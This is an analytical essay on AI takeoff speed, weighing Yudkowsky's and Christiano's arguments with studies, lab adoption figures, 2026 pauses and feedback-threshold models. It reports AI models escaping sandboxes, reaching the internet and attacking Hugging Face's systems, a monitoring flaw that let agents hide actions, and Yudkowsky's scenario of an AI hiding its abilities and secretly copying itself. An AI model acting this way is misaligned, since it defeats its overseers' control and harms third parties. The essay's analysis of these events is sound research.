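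Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra code turns into finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each one who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, output rose by these factors:

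| Measure | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Most of the gain disappears before release. Demirer and colleagues explain this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. At that elasticity, if code and human effort started with equal weight, unlimited free code would raise output at the next stage by only about 26%. They also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had generally risen but total use of new apps had not.

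These results are a reason not to infer much from the amount of code a laboratory's agents write. But they probably understate the benefit to AI research, because a laboratory doesn't have to package its experimental code for strangers or persuade anyone to download it. Its equivalent of a release is a finding that improves the next model, and none of these studies counts such findings.

### What helps now and what may have to wait

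Partial systems already help AI research, mostly in work where a person can set the goal and check the result quickly, such as building research tools, running and monitoring experiments, and making code faster. OpenAI's success rates vary widely between such tasks, but an agent can save a researcher time without mastering all of them, or even finishing one reliably. So Yudkowsky's reply is wrong about these tasks if it means that nothing works until everything works.

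These gains could still fail to speed up important parts of the field. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI becomes very good at some kinds of optimization but not equally good at finding every type of improvement to its algorithms. Laboratories might then train the same sort of model ever more cheaply while developing new kinds of model about as slowly as before.

AI may not be able to decide which questions to pursue, or when to abandon one, until systems are more complete. People can make those decisions until then, but their speed will limit the rest of the research. If the decisions make up 10% of the work, the simple version of Amdahl's law limits the labour multiplier to ten. Yudkowsky's reply is most plausible here, because an AI that suddenly gained this one ability, at a laboratory with plenty of spare AI labour, could remove that limit.

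Even an AI that could do all of a researcher's work would have to wait for large training runs to finish. It could partly avoid this wait by learning more from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that if results at a thousandth of full scale reliably predict results at full scale, a laboratory can run a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one full-scale run. Current agents can already run hundreds of small experiments. But predicting which small results will hold up in a large model takes the kind of judgement that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test lacked, so the gain from small experiments may also come late.

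## Checking for delays between what AI can do and what it is used for

A precursor that could help a lot with research has no effect until people use it. Yudkowsky expects people to leave capable AI idle for so long that the first system with a large effect will be one that doesn't need their cooperation. When he and Christiano argued about this in 2021, they switched between discussing delays in the wider economy and delays inside AI laboratories. The wider economy is slow to adopt AI because of regulators, customers and habit. A laboratory may also be slow to adopt its own AI, but it hardly needs anyone's permission. Only delays inside laboratories directly limit how much AI speeds up AI research.

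*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* similarly distinguishes "capabilities takeoff" (how quickly AI's abilities improve around human level) from "impact takeoff" (how quickly AI's effect on a particular field grows). Decisions about deployment affect impact much more than abilities. AI research is an unusual field because AI's impact on it also improves AI's abilities.

### Waiting for permission

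Most of Yudkowsky's examples concern the wider economy. He wrote that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one in an hour would gain nothing while regulators take years to approve it. Flawless machine translation would not open borders to trade and workers, because language is only one of the barriers. AI that builds houses would run into the same laws that stop people from building them. He expected that a company about to end the world could use the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before regulators could approve it.

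He concluded that cleverness succeeds in the economy only when there is enough of it to get round the rules. Making e-gold, an early digital currency, 10% better would have left it just as illegal, so somebody had to invent Bitcoin. On this view, AI's effect stays small while AI depends on human gatekeepers, then jumps when a system can act without them.

Christiano replied that AI had plenty of room to be useful in factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and computer chips, and that the whole world was unlikely to refuse it. He had also argued in 2018 that AI at the time was slow to deploy and very powerful AI would be quick to deploy, so systems in between should take an intermediate time. This argument is reasonable for delays that come from the technology itself, since a more capable system needs less setup and supervision. It is less convincing for legal delays, since a better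 product does not shorten a three-year licensing process.

A laboratory doesn't need a licence to let its AI write training code. Slow adoption elsewhere holds back AI research only indirectly, mainly by reducing the revenue that pays for computing power.

### Which system gets the money

Another of Yudkowsky's arguments does apply inside laboratories. Slightly worse AI may come first, but it may not produce a result exciting enough to persuade a company's board to spend $100 million on scaling up. In his sketch, a laboratory like DeepMind first tentatively uses a system to help build smaller AIs in a dozen experiments. The next generation works on its own design and produces something substantially better at rebuilding AIs. The excited staff give it ten times as much computing power and, after a serious debate, decide not to alert an outsider. The system then builds a much more general AI,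 which hides its abilities and secretly sets up a version of itself elsewhere on the internet.

He offered this only as one possible scenario. The extra computing power would speed up research even if the AI had not improved. If labour and compute count equally, as in the square-root formula, ten times the compute makes research about 3.2 times as fast.

Christiano answered that by then investment will already be too large for anyone to pull ahead like this. He argued that anyone who can raise a given sum to train a world-changing AI could probably have raised half as much six months earlier for a somewhat weaker AI, which would earn huge profits in the meantime. He pictured trillions of dollars of investment, with Google spending hundreds of billions on automating AI research. Yudkowsky doubted that the money would go to the right approach. He pointed out that the first atomic pile was a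 small project compared with all the military research of its day, and said that somebody might likewise spend $1 billion on the approach that works before anyone else has spent $100 million on it.

OpenAI has published some evidence on how fast a laboratory can move its resources. On 7 August 2026, it restricted work on Astra, then unreleased, because the model might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. OpenAI reports that over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work it analysed. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total before the restriction.

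So a laboratory can redirect a lot of computing power within a week without asking investors, which makes Yudkowsky's sketch more plausible. But a project that already uses a quarter of the laboratory's computing power can grow only fourfold, even if it takes all of it. To grow tenfold without the laboratory buying more, a project must start with no more than a tenth. A neglected side project could start that small, but a laboratory's main line of models is unlikely to.

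### How a delay stores up acceleration

Christiano concedes that a hard takeoff could happen if people hold AI back from research for reasons unrelated to its abilities and later change their minds. The jump would come from people's behaviour, so it could happen even if AI improved as smoothly as he expects.

Suppose a laboratory's AI makes research 1.5 times as fast, and the speed-up that AI could provide doubles every six months. In January, the laboratory decides not to let AI do any more than it already does. By July, AI could be making research three times as fast, and by the next January six times, but the actual speed-up stays at 1.5. If the laboratory then lifts the restriction, research almost at once becomes four times as fast as it was under the restriction, even though AI's abilities grew steadily throughout.

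A delay that stays the same length has no such effect. If laboratories always took a year to put new abilities to use, the actual speed-up would trail the possible one by a year but double just as often. The actual speed-up grows more slowly than the possible one only while the delay is getting longer, and grows faster while the delay is getting shorter. If a one-year delay shrank steadily to nothing over the following year, the actual speed-up would go through two years' worth of doublings in that year and rise sixteenfold. Christiano's own view that better AI is quicker to deploy therefore implies that AI's effect will grow faster than its abilities.

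The fourfold figure assumes that AI keeps improving at the old rate throughout the restriction, but progress might slow if AI had been contributing to it. METR's tentative figures for Anthropic imply a progress multiplier of about 1.7. If a laboratory like that stopped using AI for research, progress would slow by that factor, and the possible speed-up would take about ten months to double instead of six.

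| Length of the ban on use | Research speed after the ban relative to before, if AI improves as fast as ever | The same, if AI improves without AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| 3 months | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 4 | 2.3 |
| 2 years | 16 | 5.1 |

If the laboratory stops training as well, its AI hardly improves in the meantime, and lifting the ban mostly restores the old speed.

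### How quickly laboratories use their own AI

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was already generating more than a quarter of the company's new code in October 2024. The two companies may not count AI-written code in the same way, and neither figure measures how much the code helped. But Anthropic went from a few per cent to more than 80% in about 15 months, so it is not leaving working tools unused for years.

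Part of Anthropic's rise may have come from the end of a delay. In February 2025, the company released a new model together with the first version of Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude edit and run code by itself. The tool may have let people use abilities that Claude already had. Now that people write less than a fifth of the code, there can't be much unused ability left in ordinary programming. There could be more in other parts of research, where people still make most of the decisions.

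At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at list prices, and the tenth who used agents most were using more than $7,000. The total running time of OpenAI's agents has exceeded its researchers' total working hours only since June. OpenAI also found that use grew faster among researchers than in its other teams.

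The agents' success rates rose far more slowly than their use. Researchers may have been catching up with what the agents could already do, or a modest gain in reliability may have made many more tasks worth handing over. OpenAI's figures can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would suggest that AI could have sped up research more than it did.

Laboratories also use new models before the public can. OpenAI was running experiments with Astra by late July and released GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* credits an internal model with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. This early use is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's picture, in which gatekeepers delay the use of capable precursors. It also means that outsiders can see a jump on release day where staff saw gradual improvement. Christiano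 predicted this for Codex in 2021, saying that its usefulness would rise smoothly and that arbitrary release decisions would determine the size of the steps.

None of these figures would reveal a delay that the AI itself chose. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI able to conceal only 95% of what it was doing would wait until it could conceal everything. Its owners might also keep quiet about a system that would attract unwelcome attention. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The flaw makes it harder to rule out that agents concealed their abilities,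 but it isn't evidence that any did.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI restricted its most capable models several times in 2026 for safety reasons. The models were still useful for research, so these pauses resemble the case Christiano concedes. Whether AI research would speed up when the pauses ended depends on whether they had stopped people from using AI, stopped AI from improving, or both.

#### The long-horizon model

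OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work by itself for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it could also do AI research. In a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, it found a better way to reduce the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model.

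OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and submitted the result publicly on GitHub. Six later record entries cited the submission, including one by a Claude model, so a model's discoveries can spread outside a company even when the company keeps the model internal.

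After several incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It restored limited access several weeks before 20 July, with monitoring that can pause a session. Of the pauses, this one is closest to Christiano's scenario, because OpenAI stopped people from using the model and mentions no general halt to training. But researchers still had their other agents, so they lost only this model's advantage over the next best one, and few people had been using it.

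#### July and August

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says it also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let this work resume case by case. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. The largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, when OpenAI described these measures.

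Researchers seem to have used more AI over the same period. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, reads OpenAI's chart as showing that use per researcher rose from about $150 to $600 a day between July and late August. He guesses that staff had Astra before its release, in which case some of the increase may reflect a higher price per unit of work. Still, when a laboratory's training slows and its use of AI grows, any gap between what its AI can do and what it is used for shrinks.

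The restriction on Astra from 7 August mostly shifted work to other models. The total computing power used in the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2% in the following week. OpenAI lost time on its best model, but its researchers kept improving the others, and no large block of computing power sat idle until the restriction ended.

Some of the slowdown also continues after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. With a fixed amount of computing power, those models can therefore do about 17% less work than before.

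#### September

On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them with tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI had blocked internet access by then.

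OpenAI stopped both using and training its AI during this pause, so little unused capability could build up. Even if training had continued, and the possible speed-up doubled every six months, 11 days would have added only about 4%. Some agents also kept working. OpenAI had teams of them try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws in its software. This may have let OpenAI resume sooner than if it had relied on human testers alone.

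### What a longer pause would store

During a halt to training, researchers would keep having ideas and new data centres would keep opening, so the first training run after a year's halt could be far larger than the last one before it. Improvement would be slow during the halt, but the jump at the end could be bigger than any a laboratory would otherwise have made at once. Other companies would also keep improving their models unless the halt applied to them.

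The pauses of 2026 were too short and limited for much of this to happen. A government could produce a much larger effect by banning AI from AI research for two years while letting companies train new models. If the ban then ended all at once, conditions would be close to those in which Christiano himself expects a hard takeoff. If the government instead banned the training of more capable models but let researchers use existing ones, less unused ability would build up, but unused computing power would still accumulate. In either case, the government could reduce the jump by lifting the restrictions in stages.

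## Checking whether the feedback loop has a threshold

Yudkowsky's remaining and sharpest reply is that feedback loops have thresholds. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he compared two nuclear piles with neutron multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001. The piles are built almost identically, but the reaction dies away in the first and keeps growing in the second. If AI research works in a similar way, we may learn little from years of slightly useful AI about what happens once the loop sustains itself.

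### Neutrons in a pile

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split further nuclei. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. When *k* is below one, each generation is smaller than the last, and a single neutron leads to

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

neutrons in all, including itself. That comes to 10 neutrons when *k* is 0.9 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Above one, the sum has no limit. At 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles about every 693 generations for as long as conditions stay the same.

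So Yudkowsky is right that a change of 0.002 can separate two very different outcomes. But a pile amplifies neutrons long before *k* reaches one. It turns one neutron into two when *k* is 0.5, ten at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99, so anyone who counts neutrons can tell that the threshold is approaching. The reciprocal of the count is proportional to 1 − *k*, so extrapolating it to zero predicts when *k* will reach one. Enrico Fermi's team used this kind of extrapolation in Chicago in 1942. They measured the neutrons as they built the pile in layers, and worked out beforehand which layer would make it critical.

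Yudkowsky points out that an almost critical pile existed only an hour before the critical one, and that earlier systems produced hardly any net power. Both points are compatible with Fermi's prediction. The warning came from instrument readings, so people who judged the early piles by their useful output would have missed it.

The comparison also leaves out how long a generation lasts. 693 generations take 0.7 seconds if each lasts a thousandth of a second, but 173 years if each is a three-month cycle of AI research. A laboratory could therefore go from 0.999 to 1.001 without anyone noticing.

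### Reading *k* from the progress multiplier

To apply this to AI, suppose human researchers act like an outside source of neutrons. Each unit of progress leads to *k* further units through AI's help with research, where *k* is the feedback strength from earlier sections. The progress multiplier is 1/(1 − *k*). This is only an illustration, but it shows how much warning people might get.

| Feedback strength *k* | Progress multiplier |
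|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.875 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

The length of the warning depends on how fast *k* rises. If it rises by 0.05 a year, the multiplier reaches two ten years before the threshold. If it rises steadily from 0.5 to 1 within 12 months, the multiplier reaches four after six months, eight after nine and 16 after ten and a half. These gaps of 6, 3 and 1.5 months match Christiano's tentative schedule, so his schedule and Yudkowsky's pile can describe the same curve. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how quickly *k* rises from 0.5 to 1.

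All this assumes that research cycles are short compared with the time *k* takes to rise. If they aren't, the later rounds of feedback haven't happened yet, and the multiplier lags behind *k*. Suppose *k* again rises from 0.5 to 1 in a year, but each round of feedback takes three months. The multiplier starts at 2 and rises to about 2.3, 2.7, 3.4 and 4.4 in successive quarters. The loop then reaches the threshold when research is only 4.4 times as fast as it would be without AI. Slow cycles make the warning harder to interpret, but they also slow down whatever follows.

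A more serious problem is that a high multiplier doesn't always mean strong feedback. The bakery's mixer speeds up recipe improvement by a multiplier of 1.1, but its *k* is zero because a better loaf doesn't improve the mixer. Likewise, an AI system could double the pace of research even if each improvement adds little to the next. To estimate *k*, we have to know how much *more* AI speeds up research each time it improves.

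### A growth model

Economists have a standard model for this kind of question. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs for a given ability, and let *R* be the amount of research input. The growth rate of *A* is

*g* = *c* · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β),

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below one, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above zero if ideas get harder to find as the software improves. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls these the "stepping-on-toes" and "fishing-out" effects.

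The ratio λ/β is *r*, the returns to research. It gives the number of doublings in software efficiency that laboratories eventually get from each doubling of research effort. (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also uses the letter *r*, but for 1 + λ − β, so readers can't compare its figures directly with the ones here.)

Now suppose that AI supplies a share *s* of the research input and people supply the rest:

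*R* = *H*^(1−*s*) · *A*^*s*.

If human input, *H*, and computing power stay fixed, the first equation gives a growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ*s* − β). As the software improves, progress slows down if λ*s* is smaller than β and speeds up if it is larger. The threshold is *s* = 1/*r*, which is two thirds when *r* is 1.5.

The feedback loop has the same threshold as the pile. Making software 1% better raises research input by *s* per cent, which eventually makes the software another *r* × *s* per cent better. So *k* is *r* × *s*, and it reaches one when *s* reaches 1/*r*.

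The table below shows how the growth rate changes each time the software doubles in efficiency. It uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, which makes *r* 1.5.

| AI's share of research input | Change in growth rate per doubling |
|---|---|
| 0 | −24% |
| 50% | −7% |
| 60% | −3% |
| 67% | 0 |
| 70% | +1% |
| 80% | +6% |
| 100% | +15% |

The growth rate *g* hardly changes around the threshold of two thirds. It goes from falling by 3% per doubling to rising by 1% per doubling. This reversal would be even harder to see in real laboratories, because they keep adding staff and chips, which raise *g* both below and above the threshold.

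Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gets the same result from a model that includes a delay between an improvement and its effect on later research. He defines a reproduction number for AI progress, much like the one for an epidemic, as the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. As this number rises past one, the system shifts smoothly from damping small improvements to amplifying them. Burtsev concludes that a loop could be self-amplifying before anyone can tell it from ordinary acceleration. Progress can also be very fast in a loop that isn't self-amplifying, if enough people and chips are working on it.

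The smooth crossing in the table depends on *s* changing slowly. If one new model raised AI's share of research from 30% to 90%, the amount of research could jump, and so would the pace. But the sudden rise in *s* would cause that jump, even if the threshold were somewhere else.

### How strong the loop is now

One can estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency and effort to each roughly triple every year, which makes *r* about one. In the simple model, AI would then have to supply all the research input just to reach the threshold.

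The estimate of *k* uses ECI scores. Doubling a model's effective computing power, through more chips or better software, adds about 4.5 points. For *k* to reach one, those 4.5 points must double effective research effort, which means raising it by about 15% per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

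The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. If AI's help has since grown from nothing to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, the gain averages about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues therefore judge that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

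This conclusion is fragile, mainly because nobody knows *r* well. Published estimates of software progress vary widely, partly because some cover only pre-training and others cover the whole process of building a model. The table shows the recalculated threshold for each of several estimates listed by Cunningham and colleagues, assuming, as they do, that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | *r* | Share of research AI must supply | Research gain needed per ECI point |
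|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | over 100% | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 100% | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 88% | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 48% | 7% |

On the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough to cross the threshold. On the lowest, even full automation would not be enough, at least if better software only meant more copies of the same AI worker, but more intelligent AI could still push the loop over the threshold. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the same general point about such models, calling their result a "labour explosion" that sets something like a lower bound.

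The estimate of *r* is also less reliable because figures on research spending aren't published. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than the estimate assumes. If software progress hasn't sped up to match, the true *r* is lower than the estimate.

Past software gains may also have depended on growing computing power. Some improvements to training methods help mainly in very large models. If that is generally true, an *r* measured while laboratories were building ever larger clusters will overstate what better software can achieve when the clusters stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better methods help only until they match the available computing power. This possible dependence on computing power is a strong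 reason to doubt the high values of *r*.

Studies cited by Cunningham and colleagues, including a 2025 report from the research group Forethought, found that past progress in software and AI would not have accelerated without a further source of feedback. That fits with β being above zero, but doesn't settle whether AI's help can overcome it.

#### Naam's larger gap

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop is much further from the threshold. He argues that the loop would have to be roughly 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts *k* between 0.1 and 0.2, compared with nearly 0.6 from Cunningham and colleagues' figures of 9% and 15%. Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point but doubts that this will lead to a runaway without a major conceptual breakthrough.

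Much of the gap could come from how far one trusts staff surveys. Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If AI makes staff only 1.7 times as productive, as OpenAI's survey suggests, Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives about 3% a point, and the loop would need to be 4.6 times stronger. If labour and computing power also count equally in research, the same staff productivity multiplies total research effort by only 1.3, and the loop would need to be about nine times stronger. So Naam's range is plausible even under the model that seemed to contradict it.

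#### What later evidence changes

Both estimates date from September, before METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, one of Naam's arguments was that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's finding weakens this argument, at least for Anthropic.

But it doesn't put the loop above the threshold. Suppose that AI's help raised Anthropic's pace from 1 to 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been, while its models gained about 29 points on the company's version of the ECI. If that pace takes 1.7 times the research effort, AI added about 2% to research effort per point. If it takes six times the effort, AI added about 6% per point. Both figures are well below the 15% needed when *r* is one, so the loop would have to be about 2.5 to eight times stronger to reach the threshold. These figures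 also assume that Anthropic's index uses the same scale as Epoch's.

But an average over a year or two can hide a recent change. If the fourfold gain over 16 points is accurate, and AI multiplied research productivity by only 1.5 over the first ten points, then it must have multiplied it by a further 2.7 over the last six. The average would still be 9% a point, but the recent figure would be 16%, just above the threshold. This possibility is the best reason not to rely on Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion for long, and they say that the figure has been increasing.

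A faster pace doesn't prove that the loop is self-sustaining either, because Anthropic's computing power has also been growing. *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports that some critics of METR's study attribute Anthropic's gains to its spending on computing power, which is growing even faster. METR is confident that computing power didn't cause the *acceleration*. But a loop is self-sustaining only if progress would keep speeding up without more people or chips, and no laboratory has tried holding both constant.

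The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas offer another reason for doubt. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This supports a positive β, which all the estimates above already assume. The threshold depends on how large β is compared with λ.

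#### Loops that run through several companies

The feedback loop can also be stronger across a field than within any one laboratory. Suppose two laboratories each have a *k* of 0.6 from their own improvements, and each also gains 0.5 for every unit of progress the other makes, by copying its ideas or using its tools. Either loop would die away alone, but together they have a *k* of 1.1. Burtsev shows that, in general, a whole field can be self-amplifying even when none of its members is. A small example of how such gains spread is the better learning-rate method that OpenAI's long-horizon model found and a Claude model's entry later cited.

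Better AI also brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this feedback loop could keep progress accelerating even if the software loop alone were too weak. They leave it out of their estimate, partly because they expect it to be slower. Chip factories and power stations take time to build. The revenue loop can therefore bring AI closer to the threshold without making the crossing sudden.

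### When culture overtook evolution

Christiano's comparison with culture overtaking biological evolution assumes that the two were once equally fast, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can say when.

Early culture seems to have changed slowly. Hand axes kept much the same basic design for over a million years, whereas people now redesign their tools within a lifetime. If culture sped up continuously in between, at some point it must have been improving human abilities about as fast as natural selection was. To date that point, we would need to measure improvements in brains and tools on the same scale, and there is no obvious way to do that.

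The date matters because Yudkowsky bases a forecast on the same history. He says that over the last 10,000 years, people went from being mediocre at improving their own mental systems to being barely able to build AI. Because 10,000 years is a very short time for evolution, he forecasts that AI would go from mediocre to great at self-improvement in about a month.

Yudkowsky's forecast of a month is roughly right if the 65 or so years of AI research correspond to the seven million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, because 10,000 years then converts to a little over a month. But if culture caught up with evolution when our species appeared, about 300,000 years ago, the same conversion gives about 2.8 years. The forecast depends almost entirely on which date one counts from, and by Yudkowsky's own argument nobody knows which date is right.

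The history also fits both of their views about speed. Culture could have caught up with evolution at evolution's own slow pace, as Christiano holds, and then advanced so fast that evolution had no time to respond. If AI research followed the same pattern, there would be no jump at the crossover, but people would have little time afterwards.

### Systems that fizzle out

In his 2018 essay, Christiano considers a more direct argument for a threshold. Some systems might "fizzle out" after making a few improvements when they try to design a better AI, while others keep finding more. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes this passage alongside Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that a loop which feeds back on itself should either peter out quickly or "go FOOM". Steady improvement would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which Yudkowsky thought very unlikely.

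Because *k* changes as AI takes over more of the research, we can't dismiss values near one as unlikely, as we could if *k* were a constant picked at random. If *k* rises continuously from 0.2 to 2, it has to pass through values near one, and the time it spends there depends on how fast it is rising.

A loop with a *k* below one also dies out only if people stop working. A system that made ten improvements and then got stuck would look like a failure if its owners had left it alone. In a laboratory, researchers would fix whatever had stopped it and restart it, so it would add to their work. In the neutron illustration, such a system with a *k* of 0.9 would make progress ten times as fast.

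*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that the older argument shows only that progress must become very fast by the time an AI matches people at everything, because such an AI could improve itself rapidly. It doesn't show how the speed rises before then. A jump would require a separate reason why AI slightly below some level can't feed back into research while AI slightly above it can. Fission provides such a reason, because a bomb lacking one essential part is nearly useless, but people who expect a jump still need to give one for AI.

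One possible threshold is generality, since an AI may keep improving itself only once it can work out any part of its design, however unfamiliar. Christiano answers that developers would then try to get this ability as early as possible, giving up speed or low cost for it. The first general systems would therefore be weak, and probably worse than people at research.

Yudkowsky finds this very plausible but doesn't think it helps Christiano much. He argues that a developer with an exciting but weak prototype might give it 100 times as much computing power, and that nothing in Christiano's argument shows the result would take years to become dangerous. This is a fair reply, because developers can build the first version gradually and still scale it up abruptly. However, a laboratory's largest projects already use too much of its computing power to grow 100-fold overnight.

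AI may have become useful to mathematicians suddenly. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who says AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours this year. He expects AI research to follow, because it also rewards persistence and the ability to combine known methods. If he is right, AI's share of research could rise much faster than its test scores suggest. But mathematicians can check a proof, whereas the value of a research direction may stay unclear for months. The change in mathematics also took three years, which is much longer than Yudkowsky's month.

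Even a loop that crosses the threshold may stall later. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half of the computing power, and AI cuts what one of them needs by a factor of 100. The total computing power needed falls by only about half, and the other process then limits further gains. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". An outside observer might mistake the start of one for an intelligence explosion.

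Christiano wrote in 2022 that he expects *k* to exceed one well before a takeoff, while AI progress is still slow by human standards, so he doesn't treat that value as decisive. In the models, too, a threshold in *k* doesn't by itself imply an abrupt change in speed.

An abrupt change would require a large jump in *k*, very short research cycles, or both. Suppose a new model raises *k* from 0.9 to 1.5 when the progress multiplier is ten. With three-month cycles, the multiplier rises to 16, 25, 39 and then 59 over the next year, which is very fast but leaves time to notice and react. With one-week cycles, the same four steps take four weeks.

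In Burtsev's model, gains can't multiply by more than *k* in each cycle, however many researchers or AI agents a laboratory adds, because the next round has to wait for the improved system. Cycle length therefore limits how fast gains can grow. Today, a better research tool can help within days, but a better model has to go through training and testing first. Crossing Yudkowsky's threshold would be most dangerous if an AI could make itself much more capable without another long training run, because its cycles could shrink from months to hours.

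## What early acceleration does to the shape of a takeoff

Many people find Christiano's view reassuring because early acceleration seems to flatten a takeoff. "Flatten" can mean that the jump at full automation is smaller because research is already moving fast, that fewer easy improvements remain because weaker AI has already found them, or that people have longer between the first visible acceleration and full automation. Weaker AI can have the first two effects and still make full automation arrive sooner.

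Suppose a laboratory can fully automate AI research once its effective computing power (its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its software) has doubled 30 times. New chips add two doublings a year, and human researchers add one by improving the software. If AI doesn't help along the way, full automation takes ten years. Software progress then jumps from one doubling a year to, say, 20.

Now let weaker AI help with the software. As in the crossover table, it starts by adding an eighth of what people add, and its contribution doubles every year. Full automation comes after about six years. By then software is improving about nine times as fast as people alone could improve it, so the leap to 20 is only about twofold. Chips have had time to supply only 12 of the 30 doublings, which means that people and AI have already found 18 doublings' worth of software improvements instead of ten. The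 takeoff is gentler in both respects, and it comes four years early. (The example ignores that ideas get harder to find, which would push the date back somewhat.)

People in this example also have three years between software progress reaching twice the human pace and full automation. But that interval depends on how fast AI's contribution grows, and AI's help tends to shorten it. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, simulated this in 2023 and described the results in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. In his model, going from AI that could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them is about 2.5 times as fast when AI helps with research.

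### From 2x to 10x

One way to measure the interval is by how long the progress multiplier takes to rise from two, Christiano's marker, to ten, when a laboratory makes a decade of progress in a year. If people keep contributing one unit of progress a year, AI's contribution has to grow from one unit to nine, which is log₂ 9, or about 3.2, doublings. This takes 38 months if the contribution doubles every year and 13 months if it doubles every four months.

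Faster research should also shorten the doublings. In the feedback version of the crossover example, AI's share of all progress grows at a constant rate. The share is a half when the multiplier is two, two thirds once AI's contribution has doubled, and nine tenths when the multiplier is ten, so getting from a half to nine tenths takes about twice as long as getting from a half to two thirds.

| First doubling of AI's contribution after 2x | 2x to 10x with equal doublings | 2x to 10x with feedback |
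|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 38 months | 25 months |
| 4 months | 13 months | 8 months |
| 1 month | 3 months | 2 months |

### Where the forecasts fall

In 2021, Christiano expected AI's impact to take about a year to double after the crossover, rather than weeks. At that rate, the climb from two to ten would take between 25 and 38 months. In the same debate, he tentatively suggested a schedule of doublings after six months, three months and so on, which reaches ten after 9.6 months. The two timelines differ by a factor of up to four.

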